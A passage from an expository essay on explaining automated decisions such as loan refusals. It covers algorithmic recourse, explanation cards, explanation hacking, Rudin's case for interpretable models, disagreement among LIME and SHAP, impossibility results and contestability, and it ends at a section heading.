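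A true counterfactual may still be bad advice. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Recourse* that a counterfactual tells people where they need to get to, but not how to get there. The loan applicant learns that she would have qualified with an income of 46 thousand. The obvious way to earn the extra 8 thousand is to find a better-paid job, but when she does, her years in the job fall from 2 to 0. If her debt ratio stays at 0.40, her new score is 46 − 24 + 0 = 22. The 8 points she gained for income are offset by the 8 she lost for years in the job, and the lender refuses her again.

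Her debt ratio might improve a little, since it measures her debt against her income. If she owes the same amount, the ratio falls to about 0.33 and her score rises to about 26, which is still not enough. With the ratio back at 0.40, she would need two years in the new job to reach 30, the same time it would have taken if she had stayed where she was.

The counterfactual can also overstate the change she needs. If her current employer gave her a raise and she borrowed nothing more, her lower debt ratio would add to the effect of her higher income. She would then reach 30 at an income of about 43.2, which requires a raise of a little over 5 thousand rather than the 8 thousand given by the counterfactual. Karimi and colleagues give a similar example. A person with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank learns that he needs either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if he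 saves 30 per cent of what he earns, a salary of $85,000 will also raise his savings by $3,000, and together these changes get him the loan.

Karimi and colleagues trace both errors to the assumption that features do not influence one another, which a standard counterfactual makes when it changes some features and holds the others fixed. They prove that a person who acts on such a counterfactual will in general get the figures it describes only if the features they change do not affect any of the others. Income affects the debt ratio, so the loan formula does not meet this condition.

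They propose searching for the easiest action instead of the smallest change in the figures. This requires a causal model, a set of equations that describe how the features influence one another. The software first uses the person's current figures to infer what is particular to her, such as a habit of saving more than her salary would predict. It then sets the feature she would act on to its new value and recalculates every feature that depends on it. Among the actions that would lead to approval, the software recommends the easiest. It can also distinguish features that people can change directly, such as a bank balance, from those that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score.

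Karimi and colleagues tried this on German credit data. For one 32-year-old man whom the model classed as a risk, the usual method recommended being six years older, while theirs recommended waiting a year and asking to borrow $800 less. Across 50 people with unfavourable results, the usual recommendations required on average 39 per cent more effort than theirs with one type of model and 65 per cent more with another. These figures depend on how the researchers defined effort and on simple causal equations that they estimated from the data. They do not measure how anyone fared after following the advice.

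Getting the equations right is the difficult part. Wachter and colleagues knowingly treated features as independent, and argued that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. They also suggested that a lender could calculate changes in income together with changes in career, which would have helped in this case. Karimi and colleagues mention that a better-paid job changes income and length of employment at once, but they leave such actions for later work.

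The lender can avoid the worst mistakes with much less than a full causal model. It could tell the applicant that an income of 46 would be enough if she stayed in her present job, and that changing jobs would reset her years to zero. That requires someone who understands what the three features mean and spends a few minutes thinking about how people usually increase their income. If a network combined several hundred features in unfamiliar ways, it would be much harder to anticipate how a person's plans would affect her score.

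### Whether the advice still holds when she reapplies

Following advice takes time, and other things about the applicant may change along the way. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old who learns that she needs $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She works out that she can reach that amount in two years by earning more. She assumes that having more than $14,000 would not hurt her chances, and that the advice will still apply when she is 34 and has a higher income.

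The loan formula would justify both assumptions, because more income or more years in the job always raises the score. A complex model may not justify them, because it can have small, irregular regions of approval. A person who saves slightly more than the recommended amount, or turns a year older, can fall outside them. The counterfactual would still be true for its exact figures, so the applicant cannot tell from it which kind of model the lender uses.

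Günther and colleagues propose that institutions issue an explanation card with each explanation, stating how far people can rely on the advice. Their sample card, based on a model trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to save 100 marks. The advice remains valid for any larger amount, provided that she does not open a checking account. Her housing makes no difference, but a change in her job or number of dependants might. One merit of the card is that it reveals the odd condition about the checking account. A provider would have to establish these guarantees mathematically for each case, which moves the responsibility for misreadings from the applicant to the lender. However, the sample comes from a decision tree, a fairly simple type of model. For a very irregular model, an accurate card might have to warn that almost any change could invalidate the advice.

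The guarantee on such a card applies to one fixed model, but lenders retrain their models as new data arrives. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) points out that the advice can itself cause the model to change. If many applicants follow the advice, the lender's new data will describe a different population, and a model fitted to that data may draw the line between approval and refusal somewhere else.

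Suppose the lender tells thousands of people that four years in a job would have got them a loan. Many of them put off changing jobs until they reach four years, but this makes them no better at repaying. Years in the job now predict repayment less well, so when the lender refits its formula, their weight falls from 4 to 3. The applicant waits the two years and reapplies. Her score is 38 − 24 + 12 = 26, and the lender refuses her even though she did what it suggested.

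*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* sets a standard for avoiding this. Advice is performatively valid if everyone who would have satisfied the original model by following it also satisfies the updated one, no matter how much of the new data comes from people who took the advice. The standard is hard to meet because the lender has to predict how all its applicants will react. Advice that makes people better borrowers seems more likely to meet it than advice that only improves their scores. If people who pay off debt become more likely to repay, a retrained model is less likely to discount the change.

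A lender could also solve the applicant's problem without any prediction, by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period and bearing the cost if its model changed. Wachter and colleagues meant their counterfactuals only to show what a person could change given the current model. Without such a promise, "you would have been approved with four years in your job" is a statement about the past, and an applicant who reads it as an offer takes a risk the lender has not told her about.

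### Choosing the explanation that suits the institution

All the loan explanations so far have been true. The lender can say that the applicant's years in the job counted most against her, or that her income did, and it can name any of three changes that would have led to approval. In *Explanation Hacking* (2024), Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that this freedom creates an ethical problem for recourse, because an institution can select the true explanation that serves its own purposes. The term recalls p-hacking, in which researchers run many analyses and report one that gives the result they want.

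A lender that also sells debt consolidation might tell the applicant to reduce her debt ratio. A lender worried about complaints from women who had left jobs to care for relatives could avoid mentioning years in the job by naming the income of 46 or by comparing her with people in her city. A lender that wanted to discourage her from reapplying could choose the change she was least likely to manage. She would have no reason to object to any of these letters, and an inspector who tested the stated reason against the model would find it correct.

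This fault differs from unfaithfulness, and checks on faithfulness do not catch it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that where the two sides' interests conflict, the side producing the explanation can choose among many plausible ones, because there is no objective reason to prefer one algorithm or setting to another. This makes it hard for a judge or regulator to call a given explanation unacceptable. The risk is greater because the output looks like a measurement, even though someone chose the comparison group, the distance metric and the features that count as changeable.

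The institution can even choose a model for the explanation it produces. *X Hacking* (2024) describes searching through many models that perform well for one whose explanation supports a predetermined conclusion. An organisation that wanted to claim its decisions were unbiased could use automated software to find a model that appears to give little weight to a protected characteristic. Developers can also do this by accident if they keep adjusting a model until its explanations look reasonable to them.

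Anyone who explains something has to select what to mention, and a loan officer explaining a refusal in person would probably mention only one or two things. Selection becomes objectionable when the person choosing has a stake in what the listener does next and the listener cannot see the alternatives. Both conditions hold for a closed model. The three methods give the lender many true statements to choose from and make the choice easy to automate, though they do not create the conflict of interest.

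The lender could partly remedy this by choosing its comparison group and distance measure before it sees any applications, publishing them, and using them for everyone. It would then find it harder to tailor the reasons to a troublesome applicant, although it could still pick settings that favoured it overall. Another partial remedy is to give each applicant several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues suggest. For this applicant, three short sentences would cover every change to a single feature that would alter the decision. But a model with hundreds of features may have thousands of possible counterfactuals, and someone would again have to decide which few to send.

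Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that explanations of AI decisions should aim to help people understand those decisions instead of directing them towards an action. An applicant who understood how the lender weighs income, debt and time in a job could judge for herself whether a new job was worth taking. She would also notice what a recommendation about income had left out. Explanations must do more to meet this aim, and practical advice still has value, since someone who needs a loan by next spring may reasonably care more about the figure of 46 than about the reasoning behind it. But advice is safer for people who can check it against the rule. If the lender printed its one-line formula in the letter, the applicant could work out every counterfactual herself, including the one for the new job, and the lender would no longer choose which ones she saw.

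## The view that the deciding model should itself be readable

A lender can print its formula in the letter only if the model is simple enough to read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that institutions should use such models, which she calls interpretable, for decisions that deeply affect people's lives. No single test identifies an interpretable model, but its designers have usually restricted its form so that a person can follow it, for example by limiting the number of features or making the score rise whenever income rises. In her view, explaining a complex model afterwards is a poor substitute and can do serious harm.

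### Why an imitation has to fail somewhere

Many explanation methods fit a simple model to the outputs of a complex one. Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong, at least in places. Suppose the lender decides with a neural network and describes it with a short formula. If the formula matched the network for every possible applicant, the lender could discard the network and decide with the formula. If it doesn't, it misdescribes the network for some applicants.

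How much this matters depends on whether anyone knows where the formula and the network disagree. If they agree in 90 per cent of cases, about 100 of every 1,000 applicants get an account that points to the opposite decision from the one they received. An applicant cannot tell whether she is one of them, and Rudin thinks this should undermine trust in all 1,000 accounts. That conclusion goes too far if the lender can find out where the formula fails and warn people, which is roughly what some defenders of explanation methods now propose.

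An imitation can also match the outputs and give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so race could help to predict the scores even if COMPAS never used it. She would call such results summaries of a model's predictions, not explanations. A summary can still show that a score treats groups differently, but it doesn't establish how.

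The argument applies to imitations such as LIME's local models, but not to counterfactuals, which the lender can check against the network itself. Rudin's criticism of counterfactuals is that the change they identify as smallest may not be the smallest for a particular person, because the database leaves out some of that person's circumstances.

### How people read an interpretable model

The loan formula is a point score, and doctors have used hundreds of similar scores. Rudin reproduces one that predicts whether a person will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the features and the points from past records. A person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for a longer record, another for an arrest under a local ordinance, and another for being 18 to 24 on release. Someone aged 40 or over loses a point. The total corresponds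 to a risk:

| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, has two points and a predicted risk of 73.1 per cent. With the same record, a 30-year-old would be at 50 per cent and a 45-year-old at 26.9 per cent. The prisoner, his lawyer and the parole board can all do this sum and see how heavily the score relies on age.

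A rule list needs no arithmetic. An algorithm called CORELS produced the following list, which predicts arrest within two years, from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
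- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The reader starts at the top and stops at the first line that fits. For a 40-year-old with three offences, that is the last line. For a 19-year-old man with no record, it is the first line, but for a woman of the same age with no record, it is not. Readers can notice this difference without an explanation method, though they may disagree about whether it is fair.

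Additive models allow more complicated patterns. Each feature has its own curve, and the model adds up the values from the curves. The lender could, for instance, give points for each thousand of income up to 60 thousand and ignore the rest, and the applicant could find her income on a chart and read off her points. If the lender took off extra points for combining high debt with a short time in the job, she could no longer read off the points for each feature separately. SHAP works best on additive models, which people could read without it. Günther and colleagues point out in their work on explanation cards that the SHAP values for an additive model recover its curves exactly, apart from a constant.

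A model of one of these types can still be unreadable if it is too long. Rudin notes that older methods might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. She would have software look for the rule list that makes this quantity smallest:

share of past cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ, which is the accuracy she would give up to make the list one rule shorter. Suppose she sets it to 0.01 and a list of three rules gets 10 per cent of cases wrong. Its total is 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13. A fourth rule that cut the errors to 9.5 per cent would raise the total to 0.095 + 0.04 = 0.135, so the software would leave it out. Checking every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to eliminate most of them, and it found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

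Readable models also help officials use what they know about a case. COMPAS does not take into account how serious the current charge is. Judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know they need to. If a readable formula gives loan applicants 4 points for each year in their current job, a loan officer who learns that an applicant left her last job to nurse a parent can use that figure to judge how much allowance to make. If the score came from a neural network, the officer would have to guess how much the applicant's years in the job had counted.

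Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 entries. If staff get each one wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, nearly three in four forms will contain at least one error, compared with about three in a hundred for a formula with three entries. Many of these errors would not change the outcome, but a person can check three figures much more easily than 130.

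### When explanation methods disagree

Rudin's argument about imitations leaves open how often explanations go wrong in practice. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said they often found that the methods disagreed. One described a refused loan in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal according to one method and towards approval according to another.

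The team then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One dataset contained seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning that features one method ranked near the top tended to be near the bottom of the other's ranking. The methods disagreed more on a dataset with 20 features for each of 1,000 German loan applicants. On both datasets, they disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about logistic regression, a much simpler model based on a weighted sum.

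The loan formula shows that some disagreement is harmless. For the refused applicant, LIME would rank the debt ratio first, because its weight of 60 is by far the largest. SHAP would rank her years in the job first, because they account for most of the gap between her score and the average. Both rankings describe the formula correctly. Most of the data scientists knew that the numbers from different methods were not comparable, but they still expected the same features to rank highest.

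Disagreement between explanations does more harm when nobody knows how to resolve it. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. If a lender's analysts work this way, the reasons an applicant receives may depend on which method the analyst prefers.

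*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests letting developers control how much explanation methods disagree about a model when they train it. This would spare analysts some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading, so the lender would still have to check their explanations against the model.

### Hiding a rule from the explanation

A lender might also want the explanation to mislead. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that someone can build a discriminatory model for which both methods produce innocent-looking explanations.

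Both methods are vulnerable to this because they test a model on invented people. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a small mathematical example for SHAP. Two features always have the same value in the real data. SHAP mixes values from different people, so it also uses the model's outputs for combinations that never occur. A developer can change the SHAP values by changing only those outputs, while every real person still gets the same prediction.

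A lender could use the same trick. Its network might penalise a postcode for realistic applicants but ignore it for impossible ones, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. Many of the invented applicants would be impossible, so the postcode would seem to matter less than it did. If the lender instead made its decisions with a published point score, readers could see the postcode and its points. A dishonest lender could still replace the postcode with a less obvious feature that is correlated with where people live, and readers might not notice.

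*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), concludes that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. An auditor can compare outcomes across groups without an explanation of the model's reasoning, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the hospital software. But a regulator who accepts a SHAP chart as proof that a lender ignores race is relying on the lender's honesty.

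### What mathematicians have proved about attributions

A refused loan applicant might want to know whether a slightly higher income would help. An honest lender with a carefully computed attribution may still be unable to answer. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied what someone can infer from an attribution about how a model would respond to small changes in one feature.

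Their theorem covers methods with two properties. The shares must add up to the gap between the person's score and the average, and in an additive model each feature's share must depend only on its own curve. SHAP has both. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously over a range around the person's value, that the comparison data include people outside that range, and that the model could come from a family rich enough to include models made of a few straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks meet this last condition.

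A model with one feature shows the problem. Suppose a lender scores people on income alone, the average score is 48, and an applicant scores 22. Because income is the only feature, its SHAP value is the difference, −26. In one possible model, the score rises by a point for each extra thousand she earns. In another, it falls by a point for each extra thousand until her income reaches 40 thousand, then climbs steeply. Both models can have the same average score, because the average depends mostly on people who earn much more or less than she does. Her SHAP value would then be −26 under both, although earning another thousand would help her under the first and hurt her under the second.

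Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two kinds of behaviour one might want to tell apart, so no test based only on the attribution can beat guessing across all the models in the family. If a test detects a harmful response at least 90 per cent of the time in every model that has one, it must also raise a false alarm at least 90 per cent of the time for some harmless models. SHAP may still be reliable for some models, but the attribution alone cannot guarantee this, and anyone who wants a guarantee must know more about the model.

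To test whether attributions worked better on real models, the team trained ten neural networks on each of five tables of data, including one of credit applications, and three sets of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and some other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case did much better on some of the tables, but not reliably, and no method did well on images.

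Changing the feature and rerunning the model worked better in principle. In one example, a model has ten features and its output cannot change faster than a fixed rate. About 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether the output was sensitive to those features, with no false alarms and over 90 per cent of real effects detected. The result supports part of Rudin's case because it counts against a popular kind of explanation. But rerunning the model also lets the lender answer a specific question about a complex model, provided someone asks it first.

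### How much an explanation rules out

The proofs in Günther and colleagues' 2025 paper cover more kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals. Before the applicant gets an explanation, she knows her score and perhaps something about the type of model, which leaves a set of models the lender might be using. In the paper, an explanation is informative if it leaves her with a less complex set.

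They measure complexity by how well the models in a set can fit pure noise. Take *n* applicants at random, toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1, and find the model *f* in the set whose scores match the tosses best. The average result over many repetitions is called the Rademacher complexity:

R = average of [ largest value of (1/n) × Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

σᵢ is the coin toss for applicant *i* and f(xᵢ) is her score. If the set is rich enough to match almost any pattern of tosses, R is high. An explanation is informative if R is lower for the models that fit both the score and the explanation than for those that fit the score alone.

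If the applicant knows that the lender uses a weighted sum, she can work out the whole formula from her score and the effect of a small change in each feature. If she knows only that the score changes smoothly, she learns almost nothing about the model from the same information, because the model could do anything a short distance away. Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactuals are also uninformative about smooth models in general, and that SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. Counterfactuals become informative when the model cannot change too abruptly, and SHAP values when the trees are shallow. SHAP values can be uninformative even about an additive model if its curves can be arbitrarily jagged.

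The explanations are "uninformative" only in a narrow sense. An applicant who learns that an income of 46 would have been enough has learned a fact, perhaps a welcome one, but the proof means that she cannot infer from it what would happen at 45 or 47. The result also depends on how little she is assumed to know about the model. Lenders do not choose their models from every smooth function, and a lender that promised never to lower a score because of higher income would rule out many of the strange cases. Günther and colleagues conjecture that any model with useful explanations for everyone must already be simple, but they have proved only a first version of this.

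### The defenders' reply

The proofs also suggest a reply. If a single explanation gives too little information, the institution can add guarantees about how the model behaves for similar inputs. Explanation cards do this, such as the one that told a loan applicant which changes in her life would leave the advice about her savings valid. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a guaranteed region is informative, however small the region. The card therefore has to state the region's size so that the applicant can judge whether the guarantee is useful to her.

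Their card for SHAP is designed for a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and a chart shows that the values tend to rise with age among similar patients. The doctor would naturally conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk if he were older. Günther and colleagues found a case in which the chart rose but the predicted risk fell, because changing a patient's age also changed the contributions of other features. To catch this, the software varies the age of each of the 50 most similar patients and marks the range of resulting changes on the chart. The doctor can rely on her natural reading of the chart only if that range is narrow.

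The card therefore addresses Rudin's worry about the unknown 10 per cent, at least for the interpretations it covers. It checks whether the model behaves simply around one person, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. They still disagree about whether a model has to be simple everywhere or only near the person who wants an explanation. A network might apply quite different rules to young and retired borrowers, but if each rule were easy to state, cards could serve both groups well. If many cards carried warnings, the lender would learn that it could not explain its network to the people who received them.

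Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether cards prevent misunderstandings, and they admit that the SHAP card is technical. Applicants can check a point score by hand, but checking a card requires access to the network, so they have to trust the institution to compute the guarantees honestly.

Defenders can also point out that an imperfect explanation can still expose a fault. LIME revealed that a text classifier relied on the word "Posting", and Rudin herself describes a network for reading X-rays that picked up on the word "portable" printed on the image. She says that even an explainable model, not just an interpretable one, would have revealed this. A developer can run further tests when an explanation is doubtful, but a refused applicant usually can't, so she has more reason to insist on an explanation that is right in her own case.

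### What readability costs in accuracy

There would be little reason to put up with these problems if readable models were always as accurate as unreadable ones. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She thinks simple and complex models often show no significant difference in performance when the data are a table of meaningful features, such as income and debt. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by correcting mistakes in the data that it noticed when reading the models, and its most accurate models were simple ones.

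Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, which courts pay to use. She reports that the CORELS list, which uses only age, sex and past offences, had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions in Broward County. In 2018 this was strong evidence that courts gained little accuracy by using a secret model. It is weaker evidence about complex models, because COMPAS was not complex. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it. The similar results may also mean that arrests are hard to predict by any method, in which case a short list could match a much more sophisticated algorithm and still predict poorly.

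Krishna and colleagues write that complex models such as neural networks are often more accurate, while the studies Buijsman cites found no clear tendency for explainable models to do worse. Rudin advocates readable models and reports largely on her own projects, and developers have produced new methods for tables of data since she wrote. A lender would be unwise to rely on any general claim about accuracy, since it can fit both kinds of model to its own records and count the mistakes each makes.

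An institution that chooses a readable model should expect more work. Someone has to decide what makes a model readable in that field, prepare meaningful features and solve a harder mathematical problem. Rudin admits that many organisations have no analysts trained to do this. She thinks the extra work is small compared with the harm a flawed model can do in a serious decision, though people outside the institution often suffer that harm. Companies that sell predictions also have a commercial reason to avoid models simple enough for customers to copy.

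For this reason, she suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, no institution should be allowed to use an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The weaker rule may be more useful, because the stronger one doesn't cover cases where the interpretable model is slightly worse. If a lender decides 100,000 applications a year, one percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more wrong decisions, which is a lot to accept for the sake of interpretability. But if the difference is only 20 wrong decisions, applicants who can check their own scores may well get more than 20 errors corrected. The lender has to try building an interpretable model to find out how large the difference is.

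### When the formula is clear and the decision is still wrong

Readability does not make a model fair. Rudin mentions the Burgess model, a 1928 point score that officials could use to predict whether a criminal would violate parole. It gave people points towards a bad prediction for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Anyone could follow the calculation, and the officials who used it presumably found nothing odd in the categories, though readers today can see at once what is wrong with them. As Rudin argues, a published score gives people something definite to object to, but fixing it still requires someone to object and someone in charge to listen.

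The outcome a model predicts is harder to question because it does not appear in the formula. The hospital software predicted spending instead of illness, and a short point score for spending would have had the same fault. The CORELS list similarly predicts arrests, not crimes. In a neighbourhood with more police, people who behave no worse than others may be arrested more often, and the list would count their longer records against them. A readable model therefore still needs the kind of published rationale Vredenburgh asks for.

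Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system for welfare applications shows both the value of readability and its limits. The city wanted software called Smart Check to choose which applications its staff should investigate. According to a 2025 account by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, the city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model, with 15 features that did not include nationality or gender. Staff could see how much each feature added to an applicant's score, so they could discuss whether the model should use it.

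The first version nevertheless wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. The city found this by comparing errors across groups, which it could also have done with an opaque model. It reweighted the training data, and the gap narrowed. But when it tried the system on real applications, the errors fell more heavily on Dutch nationals and women, and the city abandoned the project.

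Reading the curves could not have shown whether the total was wrong more often for one group than for another, because each curve can look reasonable either way. The model was also trained on the results of past investigations, so it depended on whom officials had chosen to investigate and what they had counted as a violation. A council representing benefit recipients opposed the project because its members did not think the city should be scoring welfare applicants for suspicion at all.

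## The view that people need evidence and a way to contest

A person can know exactly why an institution decided against her and still have no grounds to have the decision reversed. If the lender gave the refused applicant its whole formula and her three recorded figures, she could work out the score of 22 herself. She would then know why she was refused, but not whether the refusal was a mistake. To win an appeal, she needs evidence of a mistake and someone who has to consider that evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues set out in detail what the evidence would have to show.

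### What makes a decision wrong

They judge decisions by the institution's own standards. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so a decision is normatively correct if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not. Since the lender cannot know this in advance, suppose its policy is to lend to anyone with more than an 80 per cent chance of repaying, and that it chose its threshold of 30 points to match. A decision is epistemically correct ("epistemic" means related to knowledge) if it follows this policy, given how likely people with the applicant's true figures really are to repay. In symbols:

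normatively correct decision: d* = y

epistemically correct decision: d = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0

actual decision: d̂ = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

A decision of 1 is an approval, and y is 1 if the applicant would repay. The function p(x) is the true probability of repayment for people with her true figures x, and τ is the probability the lender requires. In the last line, the model's estimate p̂ replaces the true probability and the figures on file, x̃, replace the true ones, and both the estimate and the figures on file can be wrong.

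A lender can have the facts about an applicant right and still be wrong to refuse the loan. For example, its policy might be to refuse everyone with the applicant's true figures, even though 70 per cent of them would repay.

Freiesleben and colleagues expect most disputes to end in negotiation and not in court. An applicant who argues from the lender's own standards has an advantage there, because the lender cannot dismiss her complaint as a difference in values. They distinguish four things she might be able to show, from the strongest to the weakest:

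| Level | What the person can show | Example from the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match the fact the institution cares about | She would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not match what her true figures warrant | More than 80 per cent of people with her true figures repay |
| Somewhere contestability | A decision about someone with similar figures would not match what those figures warrant | The lender would wrongly approve someone who earns slightly more |
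| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model misjudges the probability for someone with similar figures | It estimates 70 per cent for someone similar, and the truth is 75 |

The first two levels give the lender a reason to reverse its decision, but the last two do not, because nearly every model makes mistakes in some cases.

### Why a strange explanation is not enough

Many scholars have hoped that people could use explanations and common sense to catch wrong decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues found a promising example in German credit data. A model refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 marks, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. People don't expect asking for more money to improve their chances, so the model has probably made a mistake. But the mistake may be approving the larger loan, in which case the refusal was correct.

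They prove that this problem affects three kinds of explanation, even when the common-sense rule is correct. Their counterexamples all use one imaginary lender, which should approve people with at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying. For everyone below 50 per cent, the lender's model estimates double the true chance. Above 50 per cent, it gives safer borrowers lower estimates, so someone with a true chance of 60 per cent gets 80 and someone with 70 gets 60.

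The first rule is that similar people should get the same decision. For example, a lender refuses a woman whose true chance of repaying is 20 per cent but whose estimated chance is 40 per cent. A counterfactual explanation would tell her that the lender would have approved someone almost identical, whose true chance is 26 per cent and whose estimate is 52 per cent. Under the rule, one of these decisions must be wrong, but the mistake is the other person's approval, and her refusal is correct.

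The second rule is that a better borrower should never get a lower estimate. For a borrower with a true chance of repaying of 60 per cent, LIME would correctly show that the model's estimate falls as borrowers get safer. The model is therefore inaccurate, but it still correctly approves everyone between 50 and 70 per cent, so the fault she has found has not led to a wrong decision about her or anyone like her.

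The third kind of explanation, the anchor, comes from the developers of LIME. It is a set of conditions that almost guarantees the model's decision for similar people who meet them. For example, among loan applicants with incomes between 34 and 40, the model refuses everyone with a debt ratio of at least 0.40 and no more than three years in the job, because their highest possible score is 28. People can compare an anchor with their own view of what should be enough for a decision. In the counterexample, the anchor shows that the imaginary lender approves everyone between 25 and 75 per cent, although it should refuse those below 50. The person who receives this explanation has a true chance of 55 per cent, so the lender's decision about her is right.

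This third result is less convincing than the other two, because the person in the counterexample does not meet the conditions of the rule that the model breaks. If an applicant met conditions that really were enough for approval, refusing her would be wrong by definition. But she would have to prove that those conditions have no exceptions. For instance, people often think a high salary should be enough and forget that large debts can outweigh it.

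Huang and Grote would still let some of these people ask for a review. They distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision, and they define contestability by the lower standard, a serious possibility of error. The German applicant could reasonably ask a loan officer to look at the file again. The officer would then need better evidence to decide whether to grant the loan, and Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of such evidence.

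### A wrong figure in the file

Suppose the lender's records still list a loan that the applicant has repaid. Without that loan, her debt ratio is 0.25 instead of 0.40 and her score is 38 − 15 + 8 = 31, so the lender should have approved her.

She has to show that the recorded figure is wrong and that the right one changes the decision. If her true ratio were 0.30, her score would be 28, and the lender could correct its records and still refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want institutions to show people the data used in the decision and give them "what-if" access, which lets them enter corrected figures and see the result. Their argument that such an error makes the decision wrong assumes that the model is right. The lender can hardly dispute this assumption without questioning the model it relies on.

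A counterfactual would reveal the error only if it happened to mention her debt ratio. Huang and Grote discuss a similar mortgage application and conclude that the bank should ask applicants to confirm their records, then rerun the decision if anything is wrong. This is cheaper and more reliable than depending on a counterfactual to reveal the error. The lender could even ask applicants to check their records before it makes a decision.

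### When equally good models disagree

Now suppose that her debt ratio really is 0.40, as the file says. The lender's formula came from software and depended partly on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used in training. With different choices, the software might have produced a formula that predicts repayment just as well but multiplies the debt ratio by 40 instead of 60. The applicant would then have scored 38 − 16 + 8 = 30, and the lender would have approved her. This is predictive multiplicity, in which models that predict equally well lead to different decisions about the same person.

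Suppose the lender trains ten such models, and four approve her while six refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues use the smaller share to estimate a lower bound on the chance of error:

min(4/10, 6/10) = 0.4

The six models that refuse her are wrong if approval is the correct decision, and the four that approve her are wrong if refusal is correct. So a model picked at random has at least an estimated 40 per cent chance of being wrong about her.

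The bound assumes that her recorded figures are accurate, that the lender's model is a random draw from the same process that produced the others, and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used. Ten models give only a rough estimate, and another ten might split three to seven or five to five. Freiesleben and colleagues add that institutions should pick the comparison models at random and without looking at the person's figures. Otherwise, a lender could choose models that agree with its decision.

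The bound of 40 per cent applies to a model drawn at random, before anyone knows how it decides. It is not the chance that this refusal was wrong, because the lender has already drawn a model that refuses her. If refusal is correct, the errors are those of the four models that the lender didn't use. The split alone is not enough to determine how likely refusal is to be correct. An applicant whom the lender had approved with the same split would also have a bound of 0.4, but few people would take that as proof that the applicant should lose the loan.

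Predictive multiplicity therefore seems a better reason to review a decision than to reverse it. It shows that the outcome depended heavily on chance, which the applicant could not have learned from even a perfect explanation of the model the lender used. But the lender could reply that most of its models would have refused her too. Agreement between models doesn't prove the decision correct either. Ten models that all predicted medical spending would probably agree about most patients in the hospital programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, and would all miss the same sick people.

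### Facts the model never considered

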